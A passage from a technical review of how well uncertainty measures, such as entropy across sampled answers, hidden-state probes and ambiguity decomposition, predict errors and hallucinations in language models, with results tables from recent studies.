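The tokens' position in the response mattered more. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early, and the weaker information about whether a particular response was right was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues used the early tokens to decide how many responses to generate and the late tokens to weight each response's vote. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a simple majority vote among 256 responses, and generated 17.6% as many tokens.

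Comparing final answers across samples avoids the problem of text type. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They measured agreement, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Agreement differs from entropy but uses the same counts. They compared it with the confidence the models stated when asked. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of subjects.

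| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With two samples, agreement can only be 100% or 50%, so it can only sort questions into two groups. Adding stated confidence to two samples worked better than increasing the number of samples to eight. Agreement was a weaker signal when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length than when it answered with little reasoning, even with the same total token budget. This may be because a model that reasons at length considers and rejects alternatives within a single response, so less of its uncertainty appears as disagreement between responses.

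Measuring only the variation in answers can also miss differences in the reasoning behind them. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives an example in which most samples answer "New York City" but reach it by very different reasoning, often with unsupported claims. It proposes measuring variation in both the reasoning and the answers.

Hallucination detectors meant to assess a model's reasoning may instead rely on its final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer and Vu, 2026) proposes two tests for this. One replaces the final answer with the correct one without changing the reasoning, and the other deletes the steps that state the answer. If a detector's performance changes sharply, it was relying on the answer rather than on the quality of the reasoning. When these cues were controlled for, a simple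 scorer based on features such as hedging words and step length was competitive with more complex detectors.

### Larger and more recent models

Most of these tests used models small enough to run on a few processors, but Villani and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, and other studies have also used larger systems. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. Average entropy was 0.844 nats when the model was right and 1.567 when it was wrong. The difference is large, but the two averages don't show how much the distributions overlap, so they can't be converted into an AUROC or an error rate at a given threshold.

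Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested commercial models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from autumn 2025. They sampled five responses to each of 130 prompts and computed the entropy of the extracted answers.

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.712–0.879 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.710–0.872 |
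| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.659–0.836 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.514–0.768 |

These figures are in the same range as those for much smaller models, but they partly reflect an easy task. Thirty of the prompts asked for text that met a rule, such as a sentence about the weather with no digits. For these prompts, entropy measured how much the model's responses varied between passing and failing a program's check of the rule, and the same check decided whether the model was right. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, 0.680 on grade-school mathematics and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. The two lower figures are better estimates of how well entropy predicts errors in these models, because a system that already has a program to check the rule does not need entropy to predict the result.

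## Studies of wrong answers given with low entropy

An AUROC doesn't show how many of a model's wrong answers have low entropy. These confident errors are easy to explain when the model has learned something false, but researchers have also found them on questions that the same model can answer correctly.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) first described these errors, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with many more prompts. The *HACK* experiment used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and had three steps.

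1. Test for knowledge. The model answers each question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling. If all six answers match the reference, the researchers assume that the model knows the answer.
2. Provoke an error. The model answers the known questions again, this time with a different prompt around them.
3. Measure certainty. For each wrong answer, the researchers compute the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

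Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B passed the knowledge test on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions. The prompts in the second step were mostly harmless. Some asked for accurate answers, some imitated a hesitant user, and one told a story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test. With these prompts, the models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

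Some of these errors may have come from having fewer examples in the prompt rather than from the new wording. The prompts in the knowledge test included three example questions with answers, and the later prompts included only one.

To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues added to the hidden states a vector pointing from typical wrong answers towards typical right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the knowledge test, although most errors of both kinds remained.

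The researchers counted an error as certain if its score passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. With semantic entropy as the measure, 11% of Mistral-7B's errors on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions were certain, compared with 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version.

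These percentages cover only the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, a small part of all errors. Out of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, Mistral-7B would know the answers to about 311, get about 28 of those wrong with a realistic prompt, and answer about 6 of the 28 with low semantic entropy. It would get another 642 questions wrong in all six attempts. Some of those wrong answers may also have had low entropy, but the experiment excludes them, so it can't show what share of all errors have low entropy.

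"Certain" is also a relative term. In one of the earlier tests, an answer from Mistral-7B counted as certain if its first-token probability was above 0.5, and about 20% of the errors passed that threshold. Instruction tuning raised the probabilities of the errors, and about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Model size made little difference in the one comparison available, between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B.

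Simhi and colleagues tested whether the certain errors were just measurement noise by comparing those found with different types of prompt. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure, 13% to 27% of the certain errors found with either of two prompt types appeared with both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 4% to 10%. The certain errors are therefore partly stable, but most of those found with one type of prompt were not certain errors with the other.

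### How common confident errors are

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured confident errors as a share of all answers to FinQA questions, which require calculations based on company filings. Each model gave one main answer and eight sampled ones, and Wang called the main answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from Wang's counts.

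| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong and unanimous | Share of errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 19% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 14% | 44% |

Llama-3.1-8B made the most errors, but few were unanimous. For Qwen3-8B, checking only for disagreement among the samples would miss most of the errors. The exact shares depend on the sampling settings. Wang used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled from at most 20 tokens at each step, and freer sampling would probably have produced more disagreement.

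To explain results from three models, Chauhan (2026) proposes in *DECK* that larger models might repeat their errors more often, which would make entropy less useful for them. Chauhan calls an error "entrenched" if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample and assigns it a high probability. The table shows the AUROC of the best of six scores that compare five sampled answers.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
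|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.653 | 0.655 |
| PopQA | 0.666 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.587 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

The TriviaQA results fit Chauhan's explanation, but the PopQA results show the opposite pattern. A larger model has learned more of the well-known facts in TriviaQA, so its remaining errors may be mostly misconceptions. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, on which even a large model may have to guess. The mix of errors seems to matter more than model size alone.

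Chauhan argues that only a judge model with independent training can detect entrenched errors. Such a judge must also have learned the correct answer. GPT-4o did well as a judge of Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA answers, with an AUROC of 0.844. But the best judge of GPT-4o's own TriviaQA answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.651, about the same as comparing samples.

### Later errors in long answers

In a long answer, each sentence depends on the ones before it, so a false claim can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that a model's entropy gives little warning of these later errors. The argument starts from the disagreement between the model's probabilities, p_M, and those of a stronger model, p_O. For each candidate token x,

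δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

The mean square of any quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. Averaging over the tokens that the model might choose gives

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

The first term is the squared bias, where the bias is how much more highly, on average, the model rates its own choices than the stronger model does. The second term is the spread, which is large when the gap between the two models' ratings varies a lot from token to token.

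Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the stronger model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then δ is 0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. The bias is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 0.23, and its square is 0.05. The spread is 0.29, and adding the squared bias gives the mean square of 0.34. If the stronger model had also given 0.9 and 0.1, the bias and the spread would both be 0. The model's entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, so we can't detect the disagreement from entropy.

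Chakrabarti further claims that no part of the spread can be read from the model's own probabilities. This is too strong, because the variance of δ includes the variance of ln p_M, which anyone with those probabilities can compute. The spread also misses the most extreme confident errors. If a model puts all its probability on one wrong token, the spread is 0 and the whole disagreement is bias.

In the main experiment, four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote long answers to prompts on 401 topics. A Claude model with web search split each answer into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti calls the unsupported claims fabrications.

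Token entropy rose sharply at the first fabrication and then fell. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the false claim, reached 1.39 at its first token, and then settled at 0.63. In every model, half of the rise disappeared in less than one token. The spread, measured as a standard deviation against Qwen3-14B, took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half.

Chakrabarti concludes that the risk of error lasts longer than the high entropy that warns of it. But a few tokens is often less than the length of the next claim. Once both measures had settled, the spread was at most 9% above its earlier level, while entropy was 11% to 45% above its own. These figures show that entropy falls faster, but not that the spread stays high through the rest of the answer.

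Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy for each fabrication by comparing it with 25 other answers to the same prompt. An entailment model classified each answer as supporting the fabricated claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score was the entropy of the shares of answers in these three classes. The table compares the first fabrication in an answer with the fabrications that followed it in an unbroken run.

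| Model | First: semantic entropy | Following: semantic entropy | First: number | Following: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on later fabrications than on first fabrications. Later fabrications outnumbered first ones by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858). This ratio depends heavily on the smallest model, where it was six to one. For Qwen3-8B it was 2.2 to one.

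The fall in token entropy can't explain the lower semantic entropy. The 25 comparison answers all started again from the original prompt, so the first fabrication could not have influenced them. A likelier explanation is that later claims contain details that other answers leave out. If an answer invents the date of a minor award and none of the other 25 mentions the award, all 25 fall into the "neither" group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported the claim.

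The comparison also includes only false claims. If semantic entropy falls by the same amount on true claims later in an answer, it may still separate true claims from false ones just as well. Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detectors. Showing that detection gets worse would require separate AUROCs for early and late claims.

The evidence that errors come in runs is better. In Qwen3-8B's answers that contained both true and false claims, the next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%. One error may cause the next, or the hard parts of a topic may appear close together in the answer.

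On the same set of prompts, Qwen3-32B's estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63% to 72%. The larger model was far more accurate throughout. The paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable, which is true only of the proportional rise in errors within an answer.

### A stronger model as the standard of truth

Chakrabarti's measures of bias and spread treat the stronger model as correct, which it often isn't. Only 69% of Qwen3-14B's own claims on these prompts were labeled as supported by web search. Models from the same family may also share misconceptions, and δ would be near 0 for a false claim they agree on. Two models can also word the same facts differently, which the measures may count as disagreement.

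Chakrabarti tested some of these worries by repeating the analysis with Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model. DeepSeek-V3 comes from a different developer. Entropy still fell fastest, but with DeepSeek-V3 the average half-life of the spread was only 1.5 tokens, compared with 0.4 for entropy. The two families also divide text into different tokens, and matching those tokens adds error.

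Claude labeled which claims were fabrications, and no person checked its labels. The semantic entropy results depend on those labels but not on the stronger model. As a cross-check, Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model to δ alone and used it to separate unsupported from supported text. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, so disagreement with a stronger model is informative but a poor substitute for knowing whether the text is true.

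In a further experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the smaller model's token probabilities to reduce the spread while keeping the bias constant. Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell from 35% to 13%, and the reductions across six models ranged from 35% to 74%. The method needs the stronger model to run alongside the smaller one, and an ordinary system with access to the stronger model would probably use it to write the answer instead. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

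### Refusals and citations

Low entropy can also accompany a refusal to answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested token entropy on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 200 questions, half with known answers and half with none because they asked about things like invented people or future events. Token entropy's AUROC of 0.757 measures how well it separated answerable from unanswerable questions, not right from wrong answers.

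A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions may write "I don't know" with as little entropy as it states a familiar fact. Mason and Anand warn that entropy will therefore become less useful as models become more honest. This is true if the aim is to identify unanswerable questions. Suppose a model gets ten of them, declines eight with low entropy and invents answers to two with high entropy. Entropy flags only two of the ten questions, but those are the two with false answers, and it correctly rates the eight refusals as low risk.

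Refusals cause more trouble when a model declines a question it could have answered, because low entropy then gives no sign that the response is unhelpful. They also affect benchmarks. Chauhan's SelfAware questions are all unanswerable, so the right response is to decline. If a model consistently declines some of them and invents consistent answers to others, entropy will be low for both. This could partly explain the AUROC of 0.499, which Chauhan attributes to repeated fabrications.

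Mason and Anand report that the entropy signal reverses for citations. A model can fluently produce an author, "et al." and a year without recalling any actual paper, so an invented citation can have low entropy. A real citation requires specific details, which may be harder to recall and so have higher entropy. An entropy threshold would then flag real citations more often than invented ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The test included 25 questions about fabricated citations, but its list of question types includes none about real citations. Mason and Anand give no separate AUROC for citations. Their figure captions are also inconsistent. One describes high entropy for a plausible fabrication, while another describes lower entropy for fabricated responses in general. A proper test would compare requests for real and invented papers of the same length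 and format.

A system can look up a citation in a database whatever the entropy of the answer. Mason and Anand tested this with a budget for checking 30% of the answers. Without any checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Using entropy to choose which ones to check raised this to 90.2%, and adding a citation lookup raised it to 91.8%. With a budget of 10%, adding the lookup lowered the share of acceptable answers slightly, from 81.7% to 81.1%.

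### Detectors built for confident errors

When all the sampled answers agree, further information about errors has to come from elsewhere, so Wang looked in the hidden states, using a correctness probe like the one Phillips and colleagues tested. Wang's probe averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. Wang compared it with three log-probability scores and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. The table shows the AUROC on unanimous FinQA answers only.

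| Model | Best single output score | Output scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beat the best single output score by 0.13 to 0.15, and the margins of error exclude zero for all three models. But most of this advantage was present before the model wrote anything. The probe seems mainly to detect questions that a model is likely to get wrong, and including the answer adds at most 0.04.

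As a control, Wang also tested a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. It still reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot test that included answers of all confidence levels. Because this copy had learned nothing, the probe must have relied on surface features of the text, such as length or vocabulary. So 0.625 is a fairer baseline for the probe than 0.5, and the real gain from the model's knowledge is smaller than it appears in the table.

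The probe helped most with calculation errors, where the model found the right figures but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. Its AUROC on these errors was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output scores. If reviewers checked the riskiest 20% of all Qwen3-8B's answers, they would catch 40% of the confident errors using the probe's ranking and 25% using the combined output scores.

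These results did not carry over well to other questions. On TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions, the probe's lead was smaller, and for two of the three models it was within the margin of error. Training the probe on one set and testing it on the other reduced the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. A company would therefore need a new set of labelled answers for each task.

Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to detect errors that a model makes despite knowing the correct answer. They repeated examples of confident errors until they made up 65% of the training data. The probe outperformed existing methods by 1% to 5% on confident errors. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst.

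Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that misleading text in the prompt often led models to give wrong answers confidently, as Han and colleagues also reported. Zhou and colleagues used uncertainty computed from the logits to choose the most informative tokens, then trained a probe on the hidden states at those tokens. The probe improved detection of unreliable answers in several open models.

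Another approach is to disturb the model and see whether its answer changes. In *Beyond Output Confidence*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how stable an answer is over several randomised runs of the model and combine this with ordinary output uncertainty. The combined score beat scores based on uncertainty alone on three question sets, with larger gains on hallucinations that researchers had written to be deceptive. Stability tests are limited, though, because a firmly learned misconception should survive the disturbance as well as a fact does.

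### Whether entropy was meant to catch these errors

Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim about semantic entropy to arbitrary errors. This is a fair defence of the claim against studies of confident errors, which test semantic entropy on errors it was never meant to detect.

The defence is less useful to someone running a system, who can't tell in advance which errors will be arbitrary. Unanimous errors, which entropy can't flag, made up only 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on FinQA questions but 62% of Qwen3-8B's. Anyone relying on entropy needs to measure this share for their own model and task.

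The defence also doesn't cover all the errors that Simhi and colleagues found. Llama-3.1-8B's answer about Greenland's national animal went from right to wrong because of a prompt change that had nothing to do with Greenland. That error is arbitrary in the ordinary sense, but semantic entropy can miss it because the usual method changes only the random seed and keeps the prompt fixed.

A natural remedy is to sample answers across several wordings of the prompt. The low overlap between prompt types suggests that this would expose many confident errors, but Simhi and colleagues did not test it as a detector. It would also give some correct answers higher risk scores, because the same rewordings changed some answers that the models had given correctly six times in a row.

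Rewording a question is unlikely to help with misconceptions, because a model may repeat them however the question is worded. Wang's results also don't show that hidden states would reveal them. Most of the FinQA errors were mistakes in reading or calculation, and the right figures were in the prompt, whereas a model that has learned a falsehood may represent it in the same way as a fact.

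## Experiments that trace uncertainty to its cause

The right response to a warning signal depends on its cause. A search can't show which of two countries a user meant, and a clarifying question doesn't help someone who wants the name of any desert animal.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Maiya Goloburda and colleagues wrote three versions of each question, each with a different cause of uncertainty. The first and last questions below are adapted from one of their examples, and the middle one follows their method.

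| Cause | Question | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly around Jammu, did India officially recognise in 2003? | Search, or decline to answer |
| Output variability | What is one of India's officially recognised languages? | Give any correct answer |
| Input ambiguity | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in that region, does India officially recognise? | Ask which region |

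The answer to the first question is Dogri. The last one can't be answered until the user names the region.

Whether uncertainty counts as variability or ambiguity depends on what the user wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a prompt for agents, models that carry out tasks step by step. The agent must judge whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. If its rating of this uncertainty reaches a threshold, it must ask for clarification before acting.

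### The same question in three forms

Goloburda and colleagues started from questions with several correct answers, had GPT-5 rewrite them, and had graduate students check the results. GPT-5 was poor at writing ambiguous questions, often removing so much that only "Who said that?" was left. The students edited 218 of the 592 ambiguous questions and rejected 26. After the researchers dropped every triplet with a rejected question, 539 remained.

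The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers. On ambiguous questions, a response counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

Goloburda and colleagues compared the scores by their prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, one removes a model's answers from most to least risky and tracks the accuracy of the rest. The PRR is the total gain in accuracy over random removal, divided by the gain that a perfect risk score would give. It is 0 for random removal and 1 for a perfect ranking. They stopped after removing 75% of the answers, because few real systems could decline to answer more than that.

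Suppose four answers, ranked from riskiest to safest, are wrong, right, wrong and right. Random removal leaves the accuracy at 50% on average. Removing one, two and then three answers in order of risk gives accuracies of 67%, 50% and 100%, so the gains over random removal are 17, 0 and 50 points, or 67 in total. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers first, and the gains would be 17, 50 and 50 points, or 117 in total. The PRR is 67/117, or 0.57.

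The table shows the average PRR over the five models. Knowledge gaps can occur in every column, since a model may lack all of the correct answers. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability falls on meanings close to the main answer.

| Score | Knowledge gaps only | With variability | With ambiguity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
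| Sequence log probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every score got worse, but variability and ambiguity caused opposite errors. Variability spreads probability over several good answers and so makes them look risky, as Tomov and colleagues' proof describes. Ambiguity makes bad answers look safe, because a model asked about "that region" may pick one region and name its language every time. Gemma-3-12B's answers to ambiguous questions tended to have lower uncertainty than its wrong answers to clear questions.

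Changing the threshold can't fix both problems. Raising it lets through more of the varied correct answers, but also more answers to ambiguous questions.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. When questions had several correct answers instead of one, semantic entropy's PRR fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for Qwen-2.5-14B and rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.611 to 0.640. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 were also the only models that were less accurate on the questions with several answers. The grading may be partly responsible, because the judge marked an answer wrong if it wasn't on the reference list, and a model with broader knowledge will probably give more correct answers that the list leaves out. GPT-4.1's figures are also imprecise, because it made only 28 errors on the single-answer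 questions and 44 on those with several answers.

Four of the five models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. The prompt told them to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, so they may have noticed the ambiguity without asking about it. When asked afterwards how likely their answers were to be right, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B gave estimates that did better on the ambiguity test than any other score. Both apparently recognised some of the ambiguous questions but answered them anyway.

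### Changing the wording, the weights or the sampling

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) kept the meaning of each question fixed and changed one part of the answering process. They collected three sets of five answers and computed the semantic entropy of each set.

1. **Wording.** GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each one by greedy decoding. Taparia and colleagues call the resulting entropy input ambiguity.
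2. **Weights.** Five copies of the model, fine-tuned with different random seeds, answer the original question by greedy decoding. Disagreement among them is meant to reveal a knowledge gap.
3. **Sampling.** The original model answers the original question five times at a temperature of 0.7. This measures what they call decoding randomness.

They match each score to a remedy: a clarifying question for wording, a document search for weights, and a different decoding method for sampling. The scores don't add up to a total, since one cause can raise several of them. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting errors on TriviaQA.

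| Model | Wording | Weights | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |

Taparia and colleagues then divided the TriviaQA questions into low, middle and high groups by wording score and again by sampling score. The failure rate was 17% where both scores were low and 83% where both were high.

This large difference doesn't show that the two scores measure different causes. The researchers sorted questions by their measured scores instead of making some questions more ambiguous than others. Two noisy measurements of a single cause would produce the same pattern, because a question that scores high on both is more likely to have a high true value.

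The score based on weights predicted errors no better than chance, possibly because the five copies were too similar. They all started from the same model and had one pass of light training that adjusted a small set of added weights. With greedy decoding, they may have given identical answers to almost every question. The entropy would then be 0 for right and wrong answers alike, and tied scores give an AUROC of 0.5. If so, the experiment failed to measure knowledge gaps, and we can learn little from it about how often those gaps cause errors.

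Better measurement would still miss some knowledge gaps, because copies of one model share its misconceptions. Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, while the reference answer was *The Kentuckian*. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the phrase "first movie" may be ambiguous or that the model may lack the fact. If every copy gives the same answer to every paraphrase, the scores can't show which explanation is correct.

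The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are hard to interpret. AUROC ranged from 0.334 to 0.598. The calibration error, the average gap between the failure rate a score implies and the actual rate, was 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such large gaps suggest a measurement fault. The entailment model may have put nearly every worked solution in its own group, or the grader may have marked nearly every answer wrong. The main text and the appendix also describe different grading rules.

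### Sensitivity to wording is not the same as ambiguity

Taparia and colleagues treat disagreement between paraphrases as a sign that the user should clarify the question. But a good paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, including any ambiguity. "Who is the president of this country?" is equally unclear in every wording, and if a model always assumed the country was the United States, its wording score would be 0.

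A clear question can also get a high score. One of their examples is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. The date is exact, yet the answers to five paraphrases had an entropy of 0.72. Asking the user to clarify would not help, because the user has nothing to add.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, interpret the same behaviour as a fault in the model, which they think has partly learned to respond to particular strings of words instead of their meaning. Their remedy is to pool answers across several wordings of the same question. With six GPT-3.5 answers per TriviaQA question, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.756 when all six came from one wording and 0.803 when each came from a different wording. On Natural Questions, it rose only from 0.602 to 0.620.

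These gains suggest that rewording would also expose some of the prompt-dependent confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found, though Cox and colleagues didn't report confident errors separately.

Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers came from how the question was worded. They represented each answer as a list of numbers and split the variance into variance between wordings and variance within them. With four wordings and three answers to each, about 33% of the variance would fall between wordings even if wording had no effect. On TriviaQA, the share was 44% for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 46% for the chat version. On Natural Questions, it was 40% and 44%. Wording therefore had a real but modest effect, which was larger after the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model.

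### Clarifying the question in several ways

To measure ambiguity, an experiment has to change how the question is read. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications of a question, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The model being tested then answers each clarified version, and the total entropy splits in two:

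H[y | x] = I[y; c | x] + E_c H[y | x, c]

Here c is a clarification. The formula has the same form as the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with clarifications in place of models. The first part measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, which indicates ambiguity. The second is the average entropy that remains after clarification, which Hou and colleagues tentatively treat as lack of knowledge.

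Suppose "this country" is equally likely to mean the United States or France. After each clarification, the model gives the right president a probability of 0.9 and the other country's president 0.1. Averaging the two distributions gives each president 0.5, for a total entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy after clarification is 0.325, so ambiguity accounts for the other 0.368. If the model stayed evenly split after each clarification, the total would be the same but the ambiguity part would be 0.

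Hou and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity part could identify questions that people had labelled ambiguous. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries labelled for ambiguity. AUROC here is the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.671 |
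| Ambiguity part, clarifications by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 |

The large gain from the dataset's own clarifications suggests that finding the possible readings is the hard part. Many of the ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading Wikipedia. On a second set of instructions, which the researchers had made obviously ambiguous, the method scored 0.813 with generated clarifications.

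To save compute, they also tried changing the worked examples in the prompt instead of training several models. When they split uncertainty this way, the aleatoric part had an AUROC of 0.536, close to chance. Taparia and colleagues' lightly trained copies served the same purpose and did no better on TriviaQA.

The second part of the formula is a less reliable measure of missing knowledge because Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. If a user asks for the name of any US president, there is nothing to clarify, so the formula counts all the variety among correct answers as missing knowledge. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) adds that a single ambiguity score for the whole input can't show the user which part to clarify. It traces the score to parts of the input using Shapley values,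 a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly separates two sources of uncertainty in systems that turn clinical questions into database queries. One score measures how much interpretations of the question vary, and a high score means the question needs rewriting. The other measures how much results vary under a given interpretation. When it is high, someone should review the generated query. The paper presents these scores as a supplement to total entropy, not a replacement for it in predicting failures.

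### Diagnosing the cause from ten conflicting answers

A model's answers sometimes show why it is uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers name Robert Borden and mention that his term ended in July, while others name Arthur Meighen and mention that his began that month. Together, the answers show that the model has the relevant facts and that the question needs a more exact date.

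Nan and colleagues automate this reading of the answers in three steps.

1. Sample ten answers and compute their entropy. Keep the question only if the entropy is above 0.89 bits, or 0.62 nats. Two answers split six to four pass this threshold, but a seven-to-three split doesn't.
2. Show the question and the ten answers to a second model. The prompt attributes the answers to a man called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model decides whether the question is unclear, Tom lacks knowledge, or both.
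3. If knowledge is missing, have the second model name the missing fact or concept.

The method can't diagnose the ambiguous questions that Goloburda and colleagues found most misleading, because a question never reaches the second step if the model silently settles on one reading.

To check the labels, Nan and colleagues had a language model clarify every selected question, then sampled ten new answers. If the labels were right, entropy should have fallen most on the questions labelled ambiguous. The table shows the percentage fall in average entropy, with o1-mini as the second model.

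| Model and question set | Ambiguous | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AmbigQA | 37.1 | 28.1 | 24.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AmbigQA | 42.1 | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenBookQA | 67.1 | 53.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenBookQA | 27.7 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The order is the same in every row, and it didn't change when Llama-3-8B both answered the questions and diagnosed the cause. But entropy also fell substantially on questions labelled as knowledge gaps, where a clarification should have had little effect.

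### Circularity in the clarification check

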